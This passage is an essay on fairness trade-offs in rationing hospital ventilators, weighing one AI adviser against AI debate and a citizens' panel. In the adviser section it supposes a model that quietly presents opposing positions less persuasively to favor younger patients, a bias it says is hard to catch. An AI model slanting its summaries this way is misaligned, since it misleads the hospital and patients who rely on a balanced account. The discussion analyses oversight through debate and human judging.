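Correcting one of these faults can make another worse. In Tyler's example from research on sentencing, magistrates can fit the punishment to each offender only if they may give very different sentences for the same crime. A strict age rule for ventilators has the opposite problem, because it treats a healthy 70-year-old the same as one with advanced heart disease. If doctors could consider each patient's condition, decisions would use better information but vary more from doctor to doctor.

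Consistency over time creates a similar conflict. David Patient points out in *Pitfalls of administering justice in an inconsistent world* that it can compete with altruistic motives and moral convictions, and that decision-makers may have to adapt rules to new information. If the hospital learned in the third week that age predicted survival less well than it had thought, it would have to treat later patients differently from earlier ones or keep using a rule it knew to be worse. Reviewing the rule on announced dates is a reasonable compromise, because patients who arrive between one review and the next are still judged by the same rule.

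Appointing a new panel for each question prevents one judge's personal interests or leanings from deciding everything, but different panels will give different answers. Dolan and colleagues note that it is unclear how much each characteristic of a fair procedure matters in allocating public health care, so the hospital has no established ranking showing which rule to relax. It could ask the people it serves, preferably before they know which compromise would favor them.

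### One adviser or a human panel

A single AI adviser would avoid some of these faults. The hospital could ask one model to set out every serious position with its best reasons and list the disputed facts. Unlike in a consultancy, the model would recommend nothing. The procedure would have no speaking order, and a single document could cover a lottery, a queue and survival odds without pairing them as rivals. For a question with many reasonable answers, the adviser would probably do better than a debate on representativeness, and perhaps on accuracy as well.

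The adviser would do worse than a debate on bias suppression. A model that favors younger patients may describe the other positions a little less persuasively, and the procedure would give no one a reason to point this out. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's errors because doing so helps it win. This advantage is greatest for claims that a judge can check, so a debate may be more useful for testing the facts in the adviser's document than for choosing the rule.

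A panel of people drawn by lot from the hospital's area can give its own reasons, ask questions that neither debater raised and propose a rule nobody had thought of. It would also satisfy those who think people should make such decisions. But its members may know less about medicine than an AI model, and a talkative member can sway the others.

The panel is also hard to test. If one panel favors the lottery, the hospital would have to pay for a second to learn whether it agreed, and it is unlikely to pay for fifty. It can cheaply produce a thousand AI debates, varying the sides, the order and the wording, and look for patterns before any verdict affects a patient. But people would have to judge enough of those debates to make the patterns reliable, because an AI judge could have its own biases.
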